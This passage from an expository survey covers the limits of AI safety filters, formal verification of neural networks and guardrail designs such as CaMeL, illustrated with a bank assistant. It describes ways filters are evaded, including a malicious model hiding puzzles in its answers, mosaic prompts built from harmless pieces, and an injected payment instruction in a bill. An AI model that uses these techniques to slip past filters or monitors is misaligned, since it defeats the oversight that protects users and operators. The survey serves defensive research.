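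**A filter as powerful as the model** could do the squarings itself, but it might double the cost of the service, and Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would ensure the filter was safe. They raise a similar objection to Scientist AI, a proposed system without goals of its own that could act as a guardrail.

**A filter that reads activations** doesn't need to repeat the model's work. $M'$ has to unlock the harmful request before answering it, so by then the request is somewhere in the model's computation. The theorem doesn't apply to the linear probe in Constitutional Classifiers++, which reads activations using a tiny fraction of the model's compute. The probe might still fail, because it has to detect the request in whatever form the model represents it.

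Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs access to the model's internals and compute comparable to the model's. Their theorems support a narrower claim, that a filter can't work for every model if it lacks this access and uses far less compute than the model. The theorems don't show that a filter with access also needs comparable compute.

The proof has another gap, involving output classifiers. Once $M'$ has unlocked the request, it answers in plain language, so a classifier that reads the answer could block it without any information about the puzzle.

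### Harm that an output filter can't recognise

A second theorem deals with output filters. For every ordinary model $M$ with enough variety in its answers, Ball and colleagues construct a malicious model $M'$ and a measure of harm $H'$. The answers of $M'$ are harmful under $H'$, but no practical filter can distinguish them from the answers of $M$, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

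The construction reverses the earlier one. $M'$ hides a puzzle in the random choices it makes while writing an otherwise normal answer. $H'$ opens the puzzle and counts the answer as harmful if the message inside is harmful. Because locking a puzzle is much quicker than opening it, $M'$ can create one that the filter could not open in any practical amount of time.

$H'$ has to solve the same puzzle, so it needs an enormous amount of time as well. Ball and colleagues call it a harmfulness oracle. It represents what eventually happens in the world when people act on the answer, and nobody runs it as a program. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude clients with certain characteristics. The harm might appear only after the company has followed the plan. An easier puzzle would let $H'$ work faster, but the theorem would then cover only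 faster filters.

The theorem therefore assumes that recognising the harm takes far more computation than the filter can do. This is plausible for some long-term plans. It could also be true if the model hid something in an answer that the filter had to judge in a second but the user could spend a weekend unlocking. It isn't true of a refund promise, which is of little use to a customer who can't understand it. Ball and colleagues write that output filters fail if they are computationally weaker than the end user, so the theorem doesn't cover a filter that understands a reply as well as the bank's customers do.

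### Rewriting prompts

A filter could also rewrite prompts. If the bank's software reworded every message, it would scramble the coin tosses and destroy the puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove a limit for this kind of filter too, using watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can construct a hostile prompt that also survives them. But this requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key, and no watermark survives every possible edit.

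Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, reach a limit on rewriting through geometry, without any cryptography. They treat prompts as points in a connected space, meaning one that is all in one piece. A continuous function $f(x)$ scores how far the model's response to prompt $x$ departs from acceptable behaviour, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold $\tau$. The defence is a function $D$ that replaces each prompt $x$ with $D(x)$. If the space contains prompts on both sides of the threshold, $D$ can't have all three of these properties:

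- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that every rewritten prompt is safe.

To prove this, suppose $D$ has the first two properties. Because the space is connected and contains both safe and unsafe prompts, some prompt $z$ that isn't safe is the limit of a sequence of safe prompts $x_1, x_2, \dots$. These prompts all score below $\tau$, so $z$ scores at most $\tau$, and since $z$ isn't safe, $f(z)=\tau$. The defence leaves every $x_i$ unchanged, so the rewrites $D(x_i)$ also approach $z$. By continuity they approach $D(z)$, so $D(z)=z$. Since $D$ leaves $z$ unchanged and $z$ isn't safe, $D$ isn't complete.

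This conclusion is weak because the prompt $z$ is exactly at the threshold. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and the threshold is 0.5. A defence that replaces every number above 0.5 with 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged is continuous and never changes a safe prompt. It fails the third property only because some rewritten prompts score exactly 0.5. If real harm starts at 0.6, this defence prevents all of it, though it also alters the harmless prompts between 0.5 and 0.6. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is "true but harmless" if behaviour at the threshold is benign.

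### When prompts stay above the threshold

A stronger theorem shows that some prompts remain strictly unsafe, but it needs a condition on how steeply the score rises. Suppose $D$ never stretches distances by more than a factor of $K$. If a prompt is at distance $d$ from $z$, its rewrite is at most $Kd$ from $z$, so $D$ has moved the prompt by at most $(K+1)d$. Let $\ell$ be the most that the score changes per unit of distance along the moves $D$ makes. The defence can then lower the prompt's score by at most

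$$\ell\,(K+1)\,d .$$

Any prompt whose score is above $\tau$ by more than this amount stays unsafe after rewriting. Such prompts exist near $z$ if the score rises from $z$ in some direction at a rate greater than $\ell(K+1)$. In the numerical example, $K$ and $\ell$ are both 1, so the rate would have to be more than 2, but it is only 1, and no prompt stays above the threshold.

The condition depends on the defence as well as the model. If $D$ moves prompts in the direction that lowers the score fastest, $\ell$ is large and the condition fails. It holds when the score is steep in one direction but $D$ moves prompts in another.

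Bhatt and colleagues tested the theorem on a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour, made up of 82 scored cells that each represent a type of prompt. To meet the theorem's condition, they used a defence that moved cells almost at right angles to the direction that would have lowered their scores fastest. Three particular cells stayed unsafe, as the theorem predicted, but a developer would have no reason to choose that defence. They also tried discontinuous defences that let each cell jump toward a safe one. Jumps of at most one grid step left 55 of 66 unsafe cells unsafe, and jumps of up to eight steps left none unsafe. These jumps were only calculated on the map, so the results don't show that software could rewrite real prompts as successfully.

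### Does the trilemma apply to text?

A computer has checked the proofs, so any doubts concern the premises. Text isn't a connected space, because there is nothing halfway between "refund" and "refunds". On a finite set of separate points, every function is continuous. Bhatt and colleagues reply that a continuous score can always fill the gaps between texts, and that the theorem then applies. But the point $z$ may lie in one of those gaps and so correspond to no prompt that anyone could type.

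Filters that block prompts aren't continuous either. If the bank's filter passes a prompt that scores 0.499 and replaces one that scores 0.5 with a fixed refusal, a tiny change in the prompt causes a large jump in the result. This jump is what allows the filter to leave safe prompts alone and still be complete. *The Defense Trilemma* begins by counting input classifiers among the defences it is about, but its own list of what the theorems don't cover includes:

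- training and changes to the model's architecture
- blocklists, classifiers and other discontinuous defences
- output filters, combinations of defences and human review
- systems with adaptive thresholds, and systems that may reject or redirect prompts.

The list includes most of the safeguards that companies use. The remaining case is a single program that smoothly rewrites prompts before the model receives them.

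Bhatt and colleagues also prove a theorem for finite sets that does not assume continuity. If a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must turn two different prompts into the same one. This is because the defence turns an unsafe prompt $u$ into some safe prompt $s$ and leaves $s$ unchanged, so both become $s$.

This loss of information does a defender almost no harm. Suppose the bank's filter replaces every hostile message with "What are your opening hours?" The assistant then can't tell an attacker from a customer who asked about opening hours, but it doesn't need to. Bhatt and colleagues themselves write that the loss is "not a failure of the defense". The only practical consequence is that the bank must log attacks before rewriting them. The hard part is deciding which prompts are hostile, and the theorem doesn't limit how well a filter can do that.

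### Harmful results from harmless answers

Even a filter that judged every answer correctly could fail to prevent harm. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe what they call mosaic prompts. A user who wants a harmful result $w$ asks for harmless pieces $e_1,\dots,e_n$ in separate conversations and puts them together according to some structure $S$:

$$w = S(e_1,\dots,e_n).$$

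A malicious program may consist of functions that all have ordinary uses. Similarly, a bank customer might get the bank's assistant to confirm, in three separate conversations, that the fee was £35, that the bank always repays fees charged in error, and that this fee was an error. Together these replies come close to promising a refund, though none of them does so alone.

A more accurate filter can't solve this problem, because the verdict on each piece is already correct. If the filter blocked the second reply, it would also stop the assistant from explaining the refund policy to everyone else. The problem affects every control that checks one exchange at a time, including exchange classifiers and decoding constraints. A proof that each answer has some property doesn't imply that a combination of answers has it. In the extreme case, two permitted answers are enough to encode any text, at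 one bit per answer. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 8,000 answers, and the model would have to follow its instructions without a single error.

The attack is useful only if the model supplies something the user lacks and the user knows how to combine the pieces. Glukhov and colleagues point out that someone who could assemble a dangerous text from single letters would already have to know the text. How often both conditions hold depends on the subject, so they recommend assessing the risk case by case, along with access controls and monitoring of users. A provider that examines all of a customer's conversations together is more likely to notice the pattern, but an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models.

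Glukhov and colleagues also prove that if a filter must block any text the recipient might be able to decode into something forbidden, it must block everything or nothing, because any text could be code for any other. This requirement is very strict. It rules out "We open at nine" because somebody might have agreed on a code in which that sentence means something forbidden. They note that the result doesn't apply to filters that also consider the user's input, which may contain instructions for the code.

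### What "impossible" means

Ball and colleagues' first theorem has the form on the left, where $F$ ranges over sufficiently fast filters without access to the model's internals:

$$\exists M\ \forall F:\ F \text{ fails on } M \qquad\text{is weaker than}\qquad \forall M\ \forall F:\ F \text{ fails on } M .$$

The theorem shows that there is a model on which every such filter fails. This isn't true of every model, since one that can only answer "I can't help with that" needs no filter. The theorem therefore doesn't support Quanta Magazine's stronger reading, that the results "should always hold for any filter-based alignment system".

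The weaker statement still matters to a regulator who wants one low-compute filter for every company's models and can't inspect any of them. Ball and colleagues have this situation in mind when they argue that a single counterexample is enough. The bank needs a filter for only one model, and neither this theorem nor the inseparability theorem of Pant and colleagues rules out a proof about that model.

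*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) identifies which policies a filter can enforce exactly, meaning that it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model that can produce any finite text, this is possible if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text is forbidden. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases, but not for "programs that would perform a harmful action when run", because it would have to predict the behaviour of every possible program. When no such algorithm exists, every filter makes infinitely many errors.

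A filter that makes infinitely many errors can still make them rarely. For any fixed distribution of outputs, a finite list of likely outputs can cover, say, 99.9% of cases. A filter that passes only the permitted outputs on that list never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Amer and colleagues prove that such a filter always exists, although no general method can build one for every list when the policy is undecidable. Real models also stop at a maximum length, so an exact filter exists in principle, though it may be as impractical to build as a grammar of harmless replies.

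Whether a system is safe enough is a separate question, which depends on how often attackers succeed and what their success costs. If attackers make a share $a$ of all requests, get a forbidden output past the filter with probability $s$, and cause a loss of at least $c$ each time, Amer and colleagues point out that the expected loss per request is at least

$$a\,s\,c .$$

Suppose one in 1,000 requests to the bank's assistant comes from an attacker, 10% of these attacks succeed, and each success costs the bank £35. The expected loss is 0.35 pence per request, or £350 a day on 100,000 requests. None of the theorems gives the success rate $s$ for the bank's assistant, so the bank has to estimate it from adaptive tests and decide whether it can afford the loss.

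## Formal verification of models and of the actions they may take

The filter theorems do not rule out proving something about a particular model, such as the one a bank uses. Formal verification tries to prove, from a model's weights or the code around the model, that a property holds for every input in a stated set. By late 2026 researchers had proofs for small networks and narrow properties. Software that limits a model's actions is much easier to reason about than the model itself.

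### Proving a property for a whole set of inputs

Let $f$ be the function that a network computes, $X$ a set of inputs and $\psi$ a property of the output. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the problem as deciding whether

$$\text{for every } x\in X:\quad \psi(f(x)).$$

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output violates $\psi$. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in $X$, even if $X$ is infinite.

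A typical unit in a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant, and applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit in a small message filter computes

$$\text{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2+0.5),$$

where $x_1$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ is between 0.1 and 0.3. The sum is smallest when $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high, which gives $0.8-0.3+0.5=1.0$. It is largest in the opposite case, which gives $1.2-0.1+0.5=1.6$. Both ends are positive, so ReLU changes nothing. If the filter blocks a message whenever this unit's output is above 0.9, it blocks every message in the range.

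A verifier can pass such intervals from layer to layer, but they quickly become too wide. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each between −1 and 1. One unit computes $x_1+x_2$ and another computes $x_1-x_2$, so each result is between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the interval method gives a range from −4 to 4. The true sum is $2x_1$, which stays between −2 and 2 because $x_2$ cancels out, but the intervals don't include the information needed to show this.

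CROWN, a better method, keeps each bound as a formula in the original inputs, so its bounds are exact in this case. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's bounds with interval bounds to save memory, the final bounds moved by almost 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one.

A verifier that uses loose bounds never certifies a false property, but it often fails to prove true ones. A complete verifier avoids this by splitting the inputs into those that make a unit's sum positive and those that make it negative, because ReLU is linear in each case. If the bounds leave the signs of $n$ units undecided, there can be $2^n$ cases.

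### From aircraft to language models

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied verification to 45 prototype networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units, so checking every case could have meant checking $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, cases. The algorithm writes the network as a system of linear constraints and looks for a solution that violates the property being checked. It lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one by one, and splits into cases only when necessary. The paper proved, among other properties, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

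Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all instances. They succeeded partly because the networks were small and partly because the inputs were a few physical quantities, such as speed and course, so they could define "far enough away" in numbers.

Researchers now compare verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks included an image classifier with 138 million parameters and some transformers, the architecture that language models use. One set of problems used two transformers that classified images and had only two or three layers. The verifiers had to determine whether the label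 could change if each colour value shifted by at most 1/255.

In another set of problems, a network with 128 hidden units had to classify text, for example by recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A separate language model first turned each sentence into a vector. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box around their vectors, and used the verifiers to try to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box. Ladner and colleagues suggest that such networks could screen the inputs of larger systems. A proof would cover infinitely many vectors, but an attacker's wording might have a vector outside the box.

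The verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the worst tool gave 955. The organisers' long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that other software can check.

Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, makes verification harder. In a ReLU network, the verifier multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but in attention it must multiply uncertain numbers by each other, which produces a curved surface that flat bounds fit badly. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine two flat bounds to fit the surface better. They tested transformers with up to six layers that judge whether a review is positive, checking whether the verdict stays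 the same when one word's vector changes slightly. In the best cases, their slower method certified changes 3.6 times as large as an earlier method. On one set of reviews, it took 16 minutes per problem for the six-layer model.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used verification to check whether the most probable next token of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, stays the same under tiny changes to the vectors of the whole prompt. For 45 of 50 prompts, they verified that none of the 19 closest competing tokens could become more probable. They could verify this against the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens for only 20 prompts.

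The end-to-end results aren't strict proofs, because Zhang and colleagues linked the layers using an error term that they estimated from samples and doubled for safety. The certified changes are also tiny, at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest different token by their calibration. The original is therefore the only prompt in the certified set that anyone could type, so the results don't cover an attacker who uses the bank's chat window.

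A better verifier might not help prove that rewording a prompt leaves a model's prediction unchanged, because real rewordings often change it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token 21% of the time. They also point out that verifiers don't yet scale to a full language model, so they certified one layer at a time, using sets of activations built from known rewordings.

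Black-box verification also scales poorly. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) note in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound black-box verifier may have to try every input up to the chosen length. They propose approximating a transformer by an automaton, which is easier to analyse, and work this out for a single layer. But their construction needs the model's output for every pair of strings up to some length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, that is about $10^{20}$ pairs.

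Verifiers can handle much larger models if they consider only one prompt. *BEAVER* does this for models with up to 70 billion parameters by building a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one. If the finished answers that satisfy the rule have a total probability of 60%, those that break it have 15%, and the rest are unfinished, then the chance of an acceptable answer is between 60% and 85%. The bounds tighten as the tree grows, but they apply only to the prompt that was checked, and an attacker can use a different one.

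### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

If researchers understand how a model works, they may be able to prove something about it without checking every case. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on one-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a short list.

With lists of four numbers and 64 possible values for each, one could prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all $64^4$ lists, about 17 million. A compact proof takes less computation because it uses an explanation of how the model works. Suppose the explanation is that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it. A program can then compute from the weights the most attention the other numbers could get, and whether that could ever change the answer. One such calculation covers many lists at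 once. The result is a lower bound on accuracy, which remains valid but is poor if the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Gross and colleagues found that understanding a model better led to more efficient proofs. The main obstacle was what they call compounding structureless errors. An explanation of the model leaves out many small, patternless effects in the weights, and the proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. A larger model would have many more of these effects.

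*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should yield a short proof of a tight bound. This may be the best use of compact proofs for now. Even a perfect proof of this kind would bound only the model's average accuracy, which doesn't restrict an attacker who chooses the input.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader programme, "guaranteed safe AI", which aims to prove things about a system's effects as well as its outputs. It has three parts:

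- **A world model** describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system satisfies the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

For the bank's payment assistant, the world model might describe accounts, payees and the ways money can move between them. The specification might be that no money leaves an account without the customer's consent. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of the assistant's commands breaks this rule.

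Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, objects that nobody can model the world well enough for such proofs to mean much. A simple inequality shows how much depends on this. Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of harm in the world model is at most $\delta$, and the model's probabilities differ from the real ones by at most $\eta$ in total variation distance. The real probability of harm is then at most

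$$\delta+\eta .$$

If $\delta$ is one in a billion but $\eta$ is 1%, the guarantee is about 1%. Further work on the proof would barely improve it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a partial answer. They write that a world model needn't be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. Where the modeller is unsure, the model should allow for more outcomes than can really happen. For example, the bank can assume that fraudsters may write anything in a payment reference and prove that the money is safe regardless, so it doesn't have to predict what they will write.

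This works when harm has to pass through a few known channels, such as a payment command, but not for advice that a person might act on. A cautious model would have to include the possibility that the reader may do anything after any reply, so no reply would be provably safe. Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against a general-purpose assistant than against a payment system.

### A guardrail that considers many theories

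*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a guardrail that handles uncertainty about the world by using many world models, or theories, at once. The guardrail assigns each theory a prior probability and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. When an agent proposes an action $x$, theory $i$ has a current probability $w_i$ and predicts harm with probability $h_i(x)$.

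The guardrail doesn't know which theory is true. But observations that come from the true theory rarely count heavily against it. If its prior probability was $\pi$, the chance that its current probability ever falls below $\delta\pi$ is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true probability of harm satisfies

$$h_{\text{true}}(x)=\frac{w_{\text{true}}\,h_{\text{true}}(x)}{w_{\text{true}}}\ \le\ \frac{w_{\text{true}}\,h_{\text{true}}(x)}{\delta\pi}\ \le\ \max_i\frac{w_i\,h_i(x)}{\delta\pi}.$$

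The bound holds for every action at every time, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing the action.

Suppose the bank has two theories about a payee, that the payee is genuine or that a criminal controls the account, each with a prior of 50%. After some observations, the criminal theory has a probability of 0.1%. It predicts harm with 90% probability, while the genuine theory predicts almost none. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound is $0.0009/0.025=3.6\%$, which is 40 times the 0.09% that an ordinary forecast would give by averaging the theories. If there were millions of theories and the true one had a prior of one in a million, the same calculation would give a bound of 18,000, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

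The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list, that the guardrail has a lower bound on that theory's prior probability, and that it computes all the probabilities exactly. It also assumes that the observations come from the true theory, so if criminals can plant false records, the true theory has to account for this. "Harm" needs an exact definition as well, so the specification gap remains.

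Scientist AI, a later proposal from Bengio and others, is a system that would be trained to estimate such probabilities. It would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, and it could block an agent's actions when the estimated risk was too high. But a trained network only approximates the probabilities in the theorem, and an attacker could search for actions whose risk it underestimates, as with any classifier.

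Ball and colleagues' objection also applies here, because a guardrail as intelligent as the system it guards would itself need checking. If it had no goals, there would be one less reason to distrust it, but its estimates could still be wrong. The objection matters most for long plans whose harm is hard to recognise, since a guardrail needs no intelligence to check simpler things, such as whether a payment goes to a payee on the customer's list.

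### Keeping injected text away from decisions

Ordinary software can enforce rules like that one. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, extends this approach to agents that read untrusted text. Unlike a decoding constraint, it can enforce rules about where a value came from.

Suppose a customer types, "Pay my latest electricity bill." As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the design, CaMeL handles such a request as follows:

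1. A planning model reads only the customer's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Here the program finds the latest bill, gets the amount due, and pays that amount to "electric".
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. To get the amount, it gives the bill to a separate reading model, which can return a value but can't use tools or give the planning model instructions.
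3. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before every tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it. The policy is also ordinary code.

Suppose the bill contains an injected instruction to send £100 to Sam. Even if the injection fully deceives the reading model, the program has already set the payee to "electric", so the injection can at most change the amount. The bank can prevent this by requiring the customer to confirm any amount taken from a document.

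The agent is guaranteed to make only tool calls that the program contains and the policy allows. Like the strongest guarantees for decoding constraints, this one covers everything a third party might write and permits zero probability of failure. The proof assumes that the interpreter and the tags are correct and that the planning model never reads untrusted text. It makes no assumption about how well either model resists injections.

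CaMeL makes agents somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues report that it solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test in which agents carry out tasks with tools, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The design also doesn't suit some requests. For example, if a customer says, "Do whatever this letter asks", the planning model can't write the program without the letter's contents.

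The guarantee does not cover several kinds of harm. If the program asks for a summary of a letter, an injection in the letter can make the summary false. If the program branches on the letter's contents, an attacker can influence which branch runs. The planning model can also misunderstand an honest request. Because CaMeL trusts the user, it does not stop a customer from talking the assistant into promising a refund.

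The policies have their own specification gap, since somebody has to write them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also warns that strong guarantees about information flow are hard to establish even in restricted Python, partly because errors can change which steps run. If a program stops with an error only when an account balance is below £100, anyone who can see whether it stopped learns something about the balance, even though no tool call revealed it.

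Still, CaMeL is more precise than a sandbox, which limits the resources an agent can use. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a sandboxed agent that is allowed to send email. An injection could get it to send private data in a plausible-looking email, and the sandbox would allow this. CaMeL's policy can permit email in general but block a message that contains data its recipient may not read.

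CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it, so a denial can leave a task half finished. An attacker might cause this, for example by getting a transfer blocked after the assistant has closed the old account. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. It aims to check a program before it runs, both against rules about what must never happen and against liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens.
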